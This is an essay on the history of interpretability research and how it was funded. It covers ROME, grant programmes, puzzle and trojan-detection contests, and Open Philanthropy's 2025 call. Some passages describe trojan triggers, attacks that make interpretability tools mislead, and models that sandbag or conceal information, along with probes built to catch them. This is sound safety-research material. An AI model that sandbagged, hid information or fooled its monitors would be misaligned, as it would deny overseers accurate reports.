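C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, as required. They found k\* by averaging the MLP's internal activity over short texts that ended in the Eiffel Tower's name. For v\*, they searched for a vector that made the model answer "Rome" while still describing the tower as the same kind of thing.

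Meng and colleagues named the method Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They used it to edit GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower from Berlin, the edited model described a train journey to Rome. It also placed the tower across from the Vatican. Neither prompt resembled the sentence used to make the edit, so the model was doing more than repeating a phrase.

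They also built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts, to test three properties of an edit. The model should prefer the new fact to the true one, it should do so when someone rephrases the prompt, and it should leave similar subjects alone. The Louvre, for example, should stay in Paris. They compared ROME with several other methods, including fine-tuning, which means training the model a little more on the new fact. The results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL were:

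| Method | Prefers the new fact | Prefers it when rephrased | Keeps similar subjects right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but also made it place many of the tower's neighbours in Rome. The damage was greater on GPT-J, which was still right about only 10.3% of similar subjects after fine-tuning, compared with 78.9% after ROME. Fifteen volunteers compared ROME with a more restrained form of fine-tuning and found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent.

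ROME changed only one fact at a time, and only in one direction. After an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the model would still need a separate edit for "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". Meng and colleagues did not study logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and they presented ROME as a tool for understanding models, not as a practical way to update them. A second 2022 paper by much the same group extended the approach to many facts at once.

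ROME's edits worked best in roughly the layers that causal tracing had picked out, and Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stored facts. Peter Hase and colleagues challenged this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They compared the two methods fact by fact and found that the tracing results barely helped predict which layer would be best to edit. A successful edit therefore shows that someone can write a fact into a layer, but the model may have stored it elsewhere. ROME also did not explain how the MLP looks up facts, so it was some way from the full algorithms that Olah had asked for.

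### How much of this the grant paid for

Meng, Bau and Yonatan Belinkov thanked Open Philanthropy for "an AI Alignment grant". But they had first posted the paper in February 2022, about a month after the deadline for proposals and two months before the award date. That version already described causal tracing, ROME and CounterFact. The research must have been well under way when Bau applied, so the grant cannot have prompted it. The grant may have paid for revisions and later work.

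Meng and Bau also thanked DARPA for two contracts, one from its explainable AI programme. Government money for explainability therefore helped pay for what is probably the best-known paper connected with the call. Nobody outside the project can say how much each funder contributed.

The early lists were incomplete and left out Belinkov, of the Technion in Israel. According to the Technion's *Prestigious Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2023), he and Bau won Open Philanthropy funding for "An Initiative for the Interpretable Control of Artificial Intelligence". They planned tools to map, evaluate and control how language models process knowledge, and Belinkov hoped these would help people deal with unexpected and possibly harmful behaviour. The Technion did not publish the amount.

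Belinkov's name appears under interpretability in the 2025 version of the list but in neither of the earlier ones. The total rose by $904,665 between the last two versions. The increase may include his share, but other changes could account for some of it.

He belonged to the language research community whose usual methods did not meet Olah's requirements. He had used probes to study what translation models learn about the forms of words, and in 2021 he published a review of probes' shortcomings. By then he had also worked on causal methods, which test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. So the call could reach someone from that community, at least if he proposed something other than a probe.

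Open Philanthropy continued to support Bau's laboratory after the first award. In November 2022 it recommended $562,128 over two years for his research on interpreting language models, and in 2024 it recommended another $1,095,017 over two years. It also gave Northeastern $116,072 for a postdoctoral position in the laboratory, intended for Sam Marks to work on mechanistic interpretability. These three grants total about $1.77 million, more than anyone could request in the original call. Open Philanthropy described each as following its earlier support, so the call seems to have started a longer relationship with Bau.

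The NSF awarded Northeastern an even larger sum, $9 million of public money, for related work on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a platform that Bau leads. NDIF is meant to let American researchers run large language models and examine their internal computations, which is otherwise hard to do at universities. Philanthropic support may have helped Bau's group win this grant, but its publications could have made it a strong candidate anyway.

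Both men have stayed with interpretability. Bau and Eric Todd, also of Northeastern, were among the many contributors to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field's unsolved problems. Belinkov later spent a sabbatical at Harvard's Kempner Institute, where, according to Technion's *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov*, he studied the interpretability and controllability of AI models. Younger members of the group also stayed close to the subject. Kevin Meng, first author on the ROME paper, joined Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, and Marks joined Anthropic.

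### Fong and explanations for people

Fong was the other established interpretability researcher among the five listed in March 2024, but she came from a different part of the field. Her best-known early work, with Andrea Vedaldi in 2017, was a saliency method. It searched for the smallest part of a photograph that, when blurred, would make the classifier less confident in its answer. In a photograph of a dog, this might be the snout. Olah's first requirement ruled out explanations of this kind.

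She had also worked on a question much closer to his. In *Net2Vec* (2018), Fong and Vedaldi studied how image networks represent concepts such as "dog". They found that a concept usually needed several of the network's filters, each a set of weights that detects one pattern across an image. Many filters also helped to represent more than one concept. The Circuits researchers described this same difficulty as polysemanticity, so her award need not mean that Open Philanthropy relaxed its requirements. The list gives no project title, so it isn't enough to tell whether they were relaxed.

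After the award, Fong continued to study whether explanations help the people who read them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), she, Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues examined methods that explain a classifier's answer as a combination of concepts, such as "bed" and "lamp" for a bedroom. They found that the explanation could change greatly depending on the images used to define the concepts. Participants in a human study could handle about 32 concepts at most, far fewer than many such explanations contain. A complete description of a network using thousands of features would also be too much for people to handle, even if every feature were correct.

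### Three grantees from neighbouring subjects

Belilovsky seems to have moved towards interpretability from research on training neural networks. In 2019 he, Michael Eickenberg and Edouard Oyallon showed that image classifiers trained one layer at a time could still get good results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. In 2023 his group published a paper on the reliability of interpretability and thanked Open Philanthropy for its support, without naming a particular grant.

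Researchers commonly interpret a neuron by looking at the images that activate it most. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) found that whoever controls a model can make this method misleading while barely reducing the model's performance.

This matters for the audits Olah had in mind, because a developer with something to hide might alter the model before handing it over. The student studying the floppy-ear neurons would be harder to mislead than someone who relied on the images alone, because she also planned to read the weights. Even so, Nanfack and colleagues thought their results cast doubt on whether researchers could use this tool to build complete mechanistic explanations.

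Belilovsky's group followed this with *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024), which found that explanations based on circuits can mislead in a similar way. An altered network could still yield a circuit that looked plausible to a person. These two papers are the clearest evidence of a grantee taking up interpretability after working on something else. They do not show that Belilovsky would have ignored the subject without the money, and he must have had some interest in it to apply.

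Ganguli is harder to classify. He is a theorist who uses methods from physics to study brains and artificial networks, and much of his earlier work was on how learning proceeds in networks simple enough to analyse exactly. But in 2019 he, Hidenori Tanaka and colleagues reduced a network trained to predict the retina's responses to small circuits that explained particular responses. They were interested in biology, though their procedure was close to what the funder later asked for in its call.

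He has since applied the same kind of exact theory to image generators. In 2024 Mason Kamb and Ganguli published a mathematical account of how some of these models produce new images without simply copying their training data. They could predict a good deal of what certain trained models would generate from two simple constraints on how the models process an image. Their account explains a network's behaviour from its structure, but it doesn't identify features or circuits in the trained weights, and it has no obvious connection to deception or the other dangers that Bergal and Beckstead described.

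Grosse came from research on optimisation, the mathematics of adjusting a network's weights during training. In 2015, he and James Martens developed K-FAC, a method that speeds up training by approximating how the slope of the error changes as the weights change. The approximation later proved useful for tracing a model's answer back to the training examples that shaped it.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much one training example z influenced an answer. Retraining a large model without z would be far too expensive, so the researcher estimates the effect of giving z slightly more weight:

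influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f measures how likely the model is to give the answer, L is its error on the example, and H describes how the slope of the total error changes as the weights change. H has one entry for every pair of weights, so it is too large to write down for a model with billions of weights. A method related to K-FAC provides a usable approximation.

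In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In smaller models, the influential examples often shared words with the question, while in larger ones they were more likely to share its theme. An example's influence also dropped to almost nothing when its key phrases came in the opposite order. This resembles the one-way facts that Meng and colleagues had found by a quite different method, editing GPT.

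This work uses a model's weights but explains its behaviour mainly through its training data, so it is at the edge of interpretability as the call defined it. It is much more clearly about safety than Grosse's earlier research, and he has continued to work on alignment, partly at Anthropic. His change of subject is weak evidence of the grant's effect, because a company with a strong interest in the same questions was also supporting his research, and by 2023 concern about advanced AI had become common enough that he might have made the move without support from either.

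## Prizes, small grants and jointly funded programmes, 2022 to 2024

Open Philanthropy's next large call that explicitly covered interpretability came in 2025. Until then, researchers could win contest prizes of a few thousand dollars, ask private donors for small grants, or apply to two much larger programmes, one run by OpenAI and the other by the NSF.

### Casper's two puzzles

In February 2023 Stephen Casper of MIT published two small neural networks and challenged anyone to work out the rules he had used to label their training data. He and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, offered $1,500 in total. The money was to go to charity, so entrants could not earn anything.

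In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper wrote that he wanted to test the field on problems its researchers had not chosen. He called much of their work "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. Researchers had picked models and tasks that suited their methods, so it was unclear whether the methods would work on others. He thought that after about six years of interest from the AI safety community, mechanistic interpretability had produced no major successes and few tools that an engineer would choose for a real problem.

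The first network classified pictures of handwritten digits, but Casper's labels had nothing to do with which digit a picture showed. He compared each picture x with one fixed picture t by adding up the differences between their pixels:

d(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − tᵢ|

A picture got the label 1 if this distance was small or large, and 0 if it was in between.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved this together within a few months. They found "detectors" in the network's second-to-last layer that responded to pictures like t, and "anti-detectors" that responded to pictures very unlike it. The network answered 1 if either kind was active and 0 otherwise. They supported this explanation with causal scrubbing, a test that swaps activity at a given point in the network between pictures that the explanation implies are equivalent there. If the explanation is right, the swaps should make little difference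 to the network's performance.

Casper considered this a clear success for mechanistic interpretability, because the network had learned an algorithm that people could understand and nobody had selected it for that reason. However, he had published the picture t as a hint, and one person used it to find the rule just by experimenting with the model. Casper regretted the hint but was confident that the winners would have succeeded without it.

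The second network was a one-layer transformer, a very small relative of the networks used as language models. It took two whole numbers, x and y, and answered 0 or 1. Casper's rule starts with z = 0 and goes as follows:

1. If x² < 200√y, add 3 to z.
2. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
3. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, divide by 8, add the remainder to z and subtract 5.
4. If y < 133 − x and z < −3, add 5.5.
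5. Answer 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

For x = 60 and y = 20, the first step does nothing and the second makes z equal to −2. The third step brings it to −7, because 464 is a multiple of 8. The fourth raises it to −1.5, so the answer is 0.

Casper trained the network on half of the possible pairs, and it labelled about 97% of the others correctly. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn showed that almost all of the computation happened in the embeddings, the lists of values into which the network first converts each number. They did not recover his five steps. The network seemed to label a pair by interpolating from nearby pairs, and they argued that nobody could feasibly extract the original rule from it. Casper had asked for the rule, but he declared the challenge solved, "just with an asterisk", because he found their explanation so thorough.

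He took this second result as a warning. Researchers who study only neat tasks may come to believe that networks generally learn neat programs. If large networks mostly interpolate, translating their weights into algorithms, as Olah proposed, may produce very little that an auditor could read. But Casper's evidence from the challenges was one success and one partial success, both on tiny networks. His second rule was also unusually arbitrary. Language and photographs have more regular structure, so networks trained on them may be more likely to learn algorithms. The winning explanation also did not account for why the network's mistakes were concentrated near curved boundaries between the two answers, or why it had learned the repeating pattern from the third step so well.

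One reader of Casper's account defended toy problems, saying they require few resources and let researchers isolate one difficulty at a time. The argument resembles Christiano's advice to understand small pieces first. Casper replied that toy problems and cherry-picked tasks were part of the reason the field had been relatively unproductive.

### Hidden trojans in an image classifier

For their next contest, Casper and several colleagues used a full-sized image classifier into which they had trained 16 trojans. A trojan is a deliberate fault that makes a network give a particular wrong output when its input contains a certain trigger. Some triggers were small patches. Pasting a smiley emoji onto almost any photograph made the network classify it as a bullfrog. Other triggers were styles, such as the texture of jellybeans, or ordinary objects. The network classified photographs containing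 a fork as cicadas about 31% of the time.

Trojans are useful for testing interpretability tools because the organisers know the right answer. A convincing explanation of a naturally occurring fault may be wrong, and nobody can check it. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that real faults may not resemble trojans, and described the test as "a basic sanity check".

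The contest ran from 22 September 2023 to 22 March 2024. According to *Challenges and Prizes*, a page from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, there were two ways to win. One, with a $4,000 prize, was to help people recognise the 12 trojans the organisers had already described. Entrants submitted ten images or captions for each trojan, and 100 contractors tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and the best existing method had reached 49%.

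The organisers kept the other four trojans secret and offered $1,000 for each, to be split among everyone who identified its trigger. A spoon triggered the answer "lawn mower", a carrot "drum", a chair "coho salmon" and a potted plant "punching bag". These triggers worked only 18% to 40% of the time, so someone who tested a photograph of a chair would probably have noticed nothing. The last column of the table shows how the money would be split under the rules, based on the published results.

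| Entry | Institution | Secret trojans found | Share of the bounties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | UNIST, South Korea | 4 | $1,117 |
| Nicolson | University of Oxford | 4 | $1,117 |
| Moore and colleagues | Software Engineering Institute, Carnegie Mellon | 3 | $783 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Leap Labs | 3 | $783 |
| Nguyen | Apart Research | 1 | $200 |

Yun's team also beat the 49% record and won the $4,000. They trained an image generator to make patches that, when pasted into photographs, pushed the classifier towards the target class. They penalised patches that looked like the target itself, because a picture of a drum doesn't explain why the classifier labels other images as drums. They also checked which classes the classifier confused with the target and compared the results with those from a classifier without trojans.

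Angus Nicolson tested words. CLIP, the OpenAI model that relates images to text, represents a phrase such as "potted plant" as a list of numbers. Nicolson trained a simple conversion from CLIP's representations to the classifier's internal activity, which gave him a direction v for any phrase he typed. He then measured

sensitivity = ∇ₐy · v

where a is the classifier's internal activity and y is its score for one answer, such as "punching bag". A large value means that moving the activity towards "potted plant" raises the score. To remove associations that any classifier would learn, he subtracted the sensitivity of a network without trojans and ranked the phrases by the difference.

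Hayden Moore and his colleagues synthesised a trigger, used CLIP to describe it in words and had an image generator redraw it more clearly, but they mistook the carrot for a basket. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow generated images that strongly suggested each target class, but found that the normal features of the class tended to hide the trojan. Hieu Minh Nguyen used a method Casper's group had published earlier and identified only the spoon trigger.

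Casper and colleagues concluded that existing methods could help people find patch and object triggers, while style triggers were still very hard to find. The results are encouraging, but the organisers told entrants which wrong answer each secret trojan produced, and the two entries that found all four also used a clean network for comparison. An auditor looking for signs of deception would probably have neither advantage. Nobody found a secret trojan by tracing a circuit. The winning methods searched for images or concepts that changed the answer, so they would not have met Olah's requirement to turn weights into algorithms.

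### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI offered far more money, and offered it before any work was done. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, it announced a $10 million programme with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, for research on keeping AI systems aligned and safe when they are much smarter than people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the programme at OpenAI, wrote in a post of the same title on For Our Posterity that it opened on 14 December 2023 and that applications were due by 18 February.

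Academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The maximum was twice that of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. The University of Technology Sydney advertised the programme to its researchers as funding projects of one to two years.

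Interpretability was one of three research directions that OpenAI described individually. The others were scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and weak-to-strong generalisation, which studies how a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. OpenAI also welcomed work on honesty, robustness and several other topics.

The announcement listed only two questions about interpretability: how people can understand a model's internals, and whether this could help them build "an AI lie detector". This was much less restrictive than Olah's six requirements. For example, a researcher could record a language model's internal activity while it produces true and false statements, and train a probe on that activity to tell the two apart. A probe would not have met Olah's requirements, but it is an obvious first attempt at a lie detector. It might fail by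 learning some other difference between the two sets of statements, such as how common each claim is on the internet.

OpenAI required no experience in alignment and particularly wanted to fund researchers new to the subject. It promised a decision within four weeks of the deadline, so newcomers could find out fairly quickly whether they could afford to change subjects.

It is hard to tell how many newcomers benefited, because figures for applicants and awards do not seem to be public. The budget could have paid for five grants of the maximum size or 100 of the minimum. At least one award went to an interpretability project, Neuronpedia, which is a website for exploring the features inside models. But Neuronpedia was already part of the field, so its award is not evidence either way about whether the programme attracted newcomers.

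### The NSF's programme on safe systems

In February 2023 the NSF announced *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a joint programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It offered $20 million over two years, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million.

The call covered systems with components that learn from data, such as medical software and self-driving cars. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Only American universities and non-profits could apply. Unlike FLI's call and Open Philanthropy's 2021 draft, the call set no special limit on overhead.

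The NSF call included interpretability as a possible part of safety. NSF wrote that some cases might require "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models" to identify unexpected behaviour that black-box testing would miss. This is close to Olah's argument about unknown safety problems. NSF also warned of systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which closely resembles Bergal and Beckstead's "competent misgeneralization". Open Philanthropy probably influenced the text, though similar ideas were circulating by then.

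Open Philanthropy had less influence over the awards. The NSF organised the reviews and made the decisions, while Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the process and read anonymous reviews. In return, their $5 million supported a $20 million programme run by an agency that American academics already knew how to apply to.

NSF made 11 awards in the first round, worth $10.9 million, and did not describe any of them as interpretability research. Most concerned autonomous machines, power systems or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A team at the University of Virginia planned to test self-driving software in rare but realistic situations until it failed, then improve it. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison planned to detect data unlike anything a system had seen in training, a problem Dietterich had worked on with his 2015 grant. The two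 projects on generative AI both aimed to guarantee a system's behaviour.

A complete list of the second-round awards is harder to find. One reported award gave Han Zhao and Tong Zhang of the University of Illinois $800,000 to detect false and inconsistent answers from language models. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) describes safety measures that a computer can calculate from a model's output, which makes them a black-box method, though the researchers also planned to retrain open models to reduce unsafe answers.

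The application rules probably explain some of this. Every proposal had to define safety for the whole system, list the assumptions under which it would hold, and include a plan to validate the guarantee. The NSF returned proposals that lacked these parts without reading them. The student who studied floppy-ear neurons could have promised that her classifier would recognise dogs of every colour in clear photographs, but explaining one circuit would not have shown that it did. The call also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, which could have ruled out some work on trojans.

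The programme's applicants may also have come mainly from other fields. According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of the funded investigators had backgrounds in control theory, cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software) or formal methods (techniques for proving that a system meets a specification). Researchers in these fields were used to stating guarantees. Without a list of rejected proposals, nobody outside the NSF can tell whether interpretability researchers applied and were rejected or did not apply.

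The workshop, which Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, brought the grantees together with researchers in machine learning theory and language. Participants discussed interpretability mostly as a future direction. They thought that finding the circuits behind harmful behaviour could help defend a language model, but could also help an attacker. Like Casper, they worried that some existing studies covered only toy examples.

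The NSF also funded interpretability outside the joint programme. Its $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Northeastern University (2024) announced that May, was nearly as much as the programme's entire first round. Ziyu Yao, who attended the Pennsylvania workshop, later won $674,100 over five years from a different NSF scheme for early-career academics. That award is specifically for mechanistic interpretability of language models, according to George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI's hood* (2026). Open Philanthropy's $5 million may have done a lot for safety research in engineering departments, but there is little sign that it increased public funding for interpretability.

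### Small grants to people and new groups

Some of the smallest grants are easier to connect with results, because they paid for nearly everything the recipient did. Manifund, a non-profit, gives budgets to individuals called regrantors, who decide whom to fund. A regrantor can support someone they know without waiting for a funding call, an expert panel or a university's approval.

In August 2023 four regrantors, Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch, gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. Manifund says this money got Timaeus started. The group has since merged with an organisation called Resolution and shared in a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

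Manifund calculated that if its $143,000 had been an investor's stake, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget of its whole regranting programme to date. This is an odd way to value a grant, because a donor owns no share of a charity and a large later grant shows that another funder was impressed, not that the research was useful. Manifund published the estimate while raising money and chose the example from its most successful grants. The more modest claim that early money helped an unproven group survive long enough to impress another funder is quite plausible, although a different donor might have stepped in.

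Manifund had made two even smaller interpretability grants in July 2023. Neuronpedia received $2,500, its first funding, when it was still an idea for a game. It later became a set of open-source tools that researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic use. Joseph Bloom, who had worked as an independent researcher for six months, received $25,000 to continue for six more. During that time he released SAE Lens, a software library for working with sparse autoencoders, and later worked with DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute.

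Bloom had chosen to work on interpretability before anyone at Manifund paid him, so the grant did not draw him into the field. Its main effect was probably to let him continue. Neuronpedia later received money from several other funders as well as OpenAI, including the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals working on risks from advanced AI and other long-term problems.

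Open Philanthropy also gave $30,000 to Sincxpress Education to develop an online course on mechanistic interpretability for Udemy, a commercial teaching website, along with free videos for YouTube. According to Longterm Wiki's *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development*, Open Philanthropy had invited applications for courses on a range of topics relevant to its grants. The course was meant for people who might enter the field later. Its effect depends on how many finish it and what they do next, which the grant record doesn't cover.

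### What each size of award could buy

| Award | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Casper's challenges | $1,500, to charity | Explanations of two small networks |
| MIT contest | $8,000 in prizes | Methods for finding trojans |
| Bloom | $25,000 | Six months of one person's research |
| Sincxpress Education | $30,000 | An online course and videos |
| Timaeus | $143,000 | Starting a research group |
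| Geiger's group | $737,000 | Two years of research, teaching materials and mentoring |
| Bau's laboratory, 2024 | $1,095,017 | Two years of research on language models |

The MIT contest cost very little for the work it produced, because other funders were already supporting some of the entrants. A British government programme paid for Nicolson's doctoral training, and the US Defense Department funded the institute where Moore's team worked. For them, a few hundred dollars and a shared publication could make the problem worth their time. An unemployed newcomer could have worked for six months and won nothing. The prizes also drew attention to a test set by someone else, which Casper thought the field badly needed.

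A small grant can pay for that newcomer's time. Bloom's grant was about $4,200 a month, enough for one person to live on in many places but not to hire anyone or train a large model. Small grants are most useful for valuable work that one person can do alone, such as writing software. They also let a funder take chances on people without a track record, since the 2024 grant to Bau's laboratory would have paid for 43 grants like Bloom's. The drawback is insecurity, because the researcher has to persuade a funder again after six months.

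Laboratory-sized grants support work that takes longer and needs several people. A professor with such a grant can promise a doctoral student a salary before the student has produced anything, and can spend part of the money on computing. In September 2023, Open Philanthropy funded a postdoctoral post for Sam Marks in Bau's laboratory, and that single position cost more than four times as much as Bloom's six months of funding.

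Larger grants can also pay to train newcomers who would not have won a grant themselves. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* records a two-year grant of $737,000, awarded in September 2024, for a group led by Atticus Geiger. Besides doing its own research, the group was to write free course materials on mechanistic interpretability and run a mentoring programme. Students could join the programme without first finding a funder, but the group had to select them.

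## Open Philanthropy's 2025 call and the conditions it set for interpretability

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a call for technical AI safety research. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, about two and a half times what it had awarded through the 2021 call, and was willing to spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas. Projects had to study large language models, or at least produce insights that might plausibly apply to them.

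Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, with a star beside the eight it was especially eager to fund and a dagger beside three for which it would have a high bar. Seven areas came under "model transparency", but only one of those, applications of white-box techniques, had a star. Work on more transparent architectures had a dagger. The remaining areas were grouped under adversarial machine learning, sophisticated misbehaviour in language models, "trust from first principles" and alternative approaches to reducing risk.

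Interpretability therefore had the longest list of topics but few of the favourites. Four of the five areas in adversarial machine learning had stars.

### Steering a model and beating a prompt

Open Philanthropy wanted practical uses of interpretability partly because there were so few. It noted in the call that researchers had found few cases in which interpretability outperformed black-box methods. It still thought that partial understanding could reduce risk, and that using white-box methods on real problems was a good way to improve those methods.

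Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a separate guide to the research areas, set one condition for these projects, that applicants compare their method with the strongest white-box and black-box baselines available. A baseline is an existing way of doing the same job.

Its example was work by Durmus and colleagues, who had tried to make a language model less biased by steering it with SAE features. An SAE gives each feature a direction d in the model's internal activity a. A researcher can turn the feature up or down by running the model with

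a′ = a + αd

where α sets the strength and sign of the change. Durmus and colleagues found that this did not outperform prompt engineering, which means rewording the instructions until the model behaves as wanted. Prompt engineering needs no SAE and no access to the model's weights.

An invented project shows what a passing proposal would have to measure. A researcher wants a language model to stop treating men and women differently when it scores job applications. She finds an SAE feature that seems to represent gender and turns it down. Then she takes 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and counts the pairs that get different scores. She also gives the model a general knowledge test, in case steering has damaged something else. Her results, also invented, are:

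| Method | Pairs scored differently | General test |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 300 | 80% |
| Steering with the SAE feature | 120 | 76% |
| Steering without an SAE | 130 | 77% |
| Best prompt | 100 | 80% |
| Fine-tuning | 90 | 79% |
| Best prompt and SAE feature together | 50 | 78% |

If the researcher had compared SAE steering only with the unchanged model, she could have reported that it removed 60% of the bias. But a good prompt removes more without lowering the score on the general test. The last row is more interesting because adding SAE steering to the prompt halves the remaining bias. Open Philanthropy expected that such combinations might beat either kind of method alone. The researcher would still need to try the prompt with ordinary steering before crediting the SAE.

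She would also have to state in advance what each method may use. If fine-tuning gets 5,000 labelled examples and steering gets 50, the result may reflect the amount of data more than the method. She should tune the prompt as carefully as the steering, and tune both on applications that are not in the final count. Where appropriate, Open Philanthropy also wanted comparisons with training on human feedback and with adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. It preferred tests that other researchers could reuse as benchmarks.

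Open Philanthropy suggested some situations where prompts might fail and steering might work. In one, a model "doubles down", concealing information even when the prompt tells it not to. In another, the task needs a long, detailed prompt. Open Philanthropy was also interested in testing some researchers' belief that steering would generalise better than fine-tuning from a small set of good examples, for instance by making a model more truthful on subjects those examples did not cover.

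Other suggested applications included finding inputs that make a model misbehave and getting a model to show its full abilities in a safety test when it might be "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly). Open Philanthropy expected current methods to fail at many of these tasks because they didn't explain the model's computation faithfully enough. It was willing to fund research into why they failed, so applicants didn't have to promise to beat the baseline.

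### Erasing knowledge and estimating rare failures

The guide contained an especially strict test for "unlearning", which means removing knowledge from a model, such as knowledge of how to make dangerous viruses. A model that refuses to discuss viruses may still have the knowledge, and someone who steals the weights could retrain it to answer.

In the test that Open Philanthropy preferred, a developer tries to remove, say, 100 facts from a model. An opposing team then gets the weights and retrains the model on only 80 of those facts. If the model recovers the other 20, they must still have been in the weights. Existing removal methods had failed this test badly, and Open Philanthropy suggested that interpretability might lead to a better method. This would be a demanding application, because the researcher would have to find where the model keeps its knowledge and remove it without relying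 on the model's outward behaviour.

Open Philanthropy also starred a white-box topic that it had placed outside the transparency cluster, the estimation of rare misbehaviour. If a model does something terrible on one input in a billion, a million test inputs will almost certainly miss it. A common solution is importance sampling. The researcher draws inputs from a distribution Q in which the bad behaviour is more common, then corrects for having done so:

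p = E over x from Q of [B(x) · D(x)/Q(x)]

Here B(x) is 1 if the model misbehaves on input x and 0 otherwise, and D is the distribution of inputs in real use. An input that is 1,000 times as common in Q as in D counts for a thousandth as much. But the researcher must already be able to find bad inputs. Activation extrapolation instead uses the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs to estimate how often that activity would reach a state that produces the bad output.

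Wu and Hilton had compared activation extrapolation with importance sampling and found importance sampling superior. Open Philanthropy nevertheless preferred proposals to improve activation extrapolation, which might still work when the behaviour is too rare for anyone to find an example. It suggested checking new methods on behaviour common enough to count directly. A proposal could therefore still succeed if its method had lost to a baseline, as long as the applicant had good reason to expect the method to beat that baseline on harder problems.

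White-box methods appeared in another starred area too, alternatives to adversarial training. Instead of searching for a sentence that makes a model misbehave, developers can search for a small change δ to its internal activity that does, and train the model to behave well anyway:

minimise over θ the largest L(θ, a + δ) for ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where θ is the model's weights, L measures how badly it behaves and ε limits the size of the change. If ε is too small, the search may miss dangerous states. If it is too large, the developers may train against states that no real input could produce. Open Philanthropy suggested using an SAE's features to describe the realistic states better. The single star in the transparency cluster thus understates its interest in methods that look inside a model.

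### Probes as monitors

A monitor that reads only a model's answers may miss a subtle lie or a flaw hidden in computer code. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether probes could catch these by reading the model's internal activity while it runs. The usual probe is cheap. It calculates

score = w · a + b

and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Researchers train w and b on examples that they have labelled as good or bad.

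Earlier experiments had used probes to detect false statements, harmful answers and code that tampered with its own tests. As far as Open Philanthropy knew, none of these probes had yet proved useful for realistic oversight.

The right baseline depended on how many labelled examples were available. With plenty, applicants had to compare the probe with the same model fine-tuned as a classifier. With few, they might compare it with a model that was only prompted to detect bad behaviour. A probe that did worse than the baseline could still be useful if using both together caught more cases. For instance, it might miss more lies overall but detect some that the baseline missed.

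Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in lie detectors, as OpenAI had been in its Superalignment Fast Grants. It preferred probes that detect when a model is about to say something false over probes that distinguish true sentences from false ones as the model reads them. A model can recognise that a sentence it reads is false and still answer honestly.

Open Philanthropy also wanted probes to work outside their training data. A researcher could collect several kinds of lie, such as bluffs in a game and false answers that the model repeats under questioning. They could then train the probe on a few kinds and test it on the rest, and an opposing team could look for lies the probe missed. These tests matter because researchers cannot easily collect real cases of a model successfully deceiving its developers, so they will usually have to train probes on staged examples.

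Probes had not met Olah's requirements in 2021, but by 2025 they had their own research area. The guide twice referred applicants to Belinkov, a probing specialist who had shared in Bau's award from the earlier call.

### Features that sparse autoencoders miss

Open Philanthropy called sparse autoencoders and related methods a significant breakthrough but did not want another long series of small improvements. Applicants in this area had to name the limitation they aimed to overcome.

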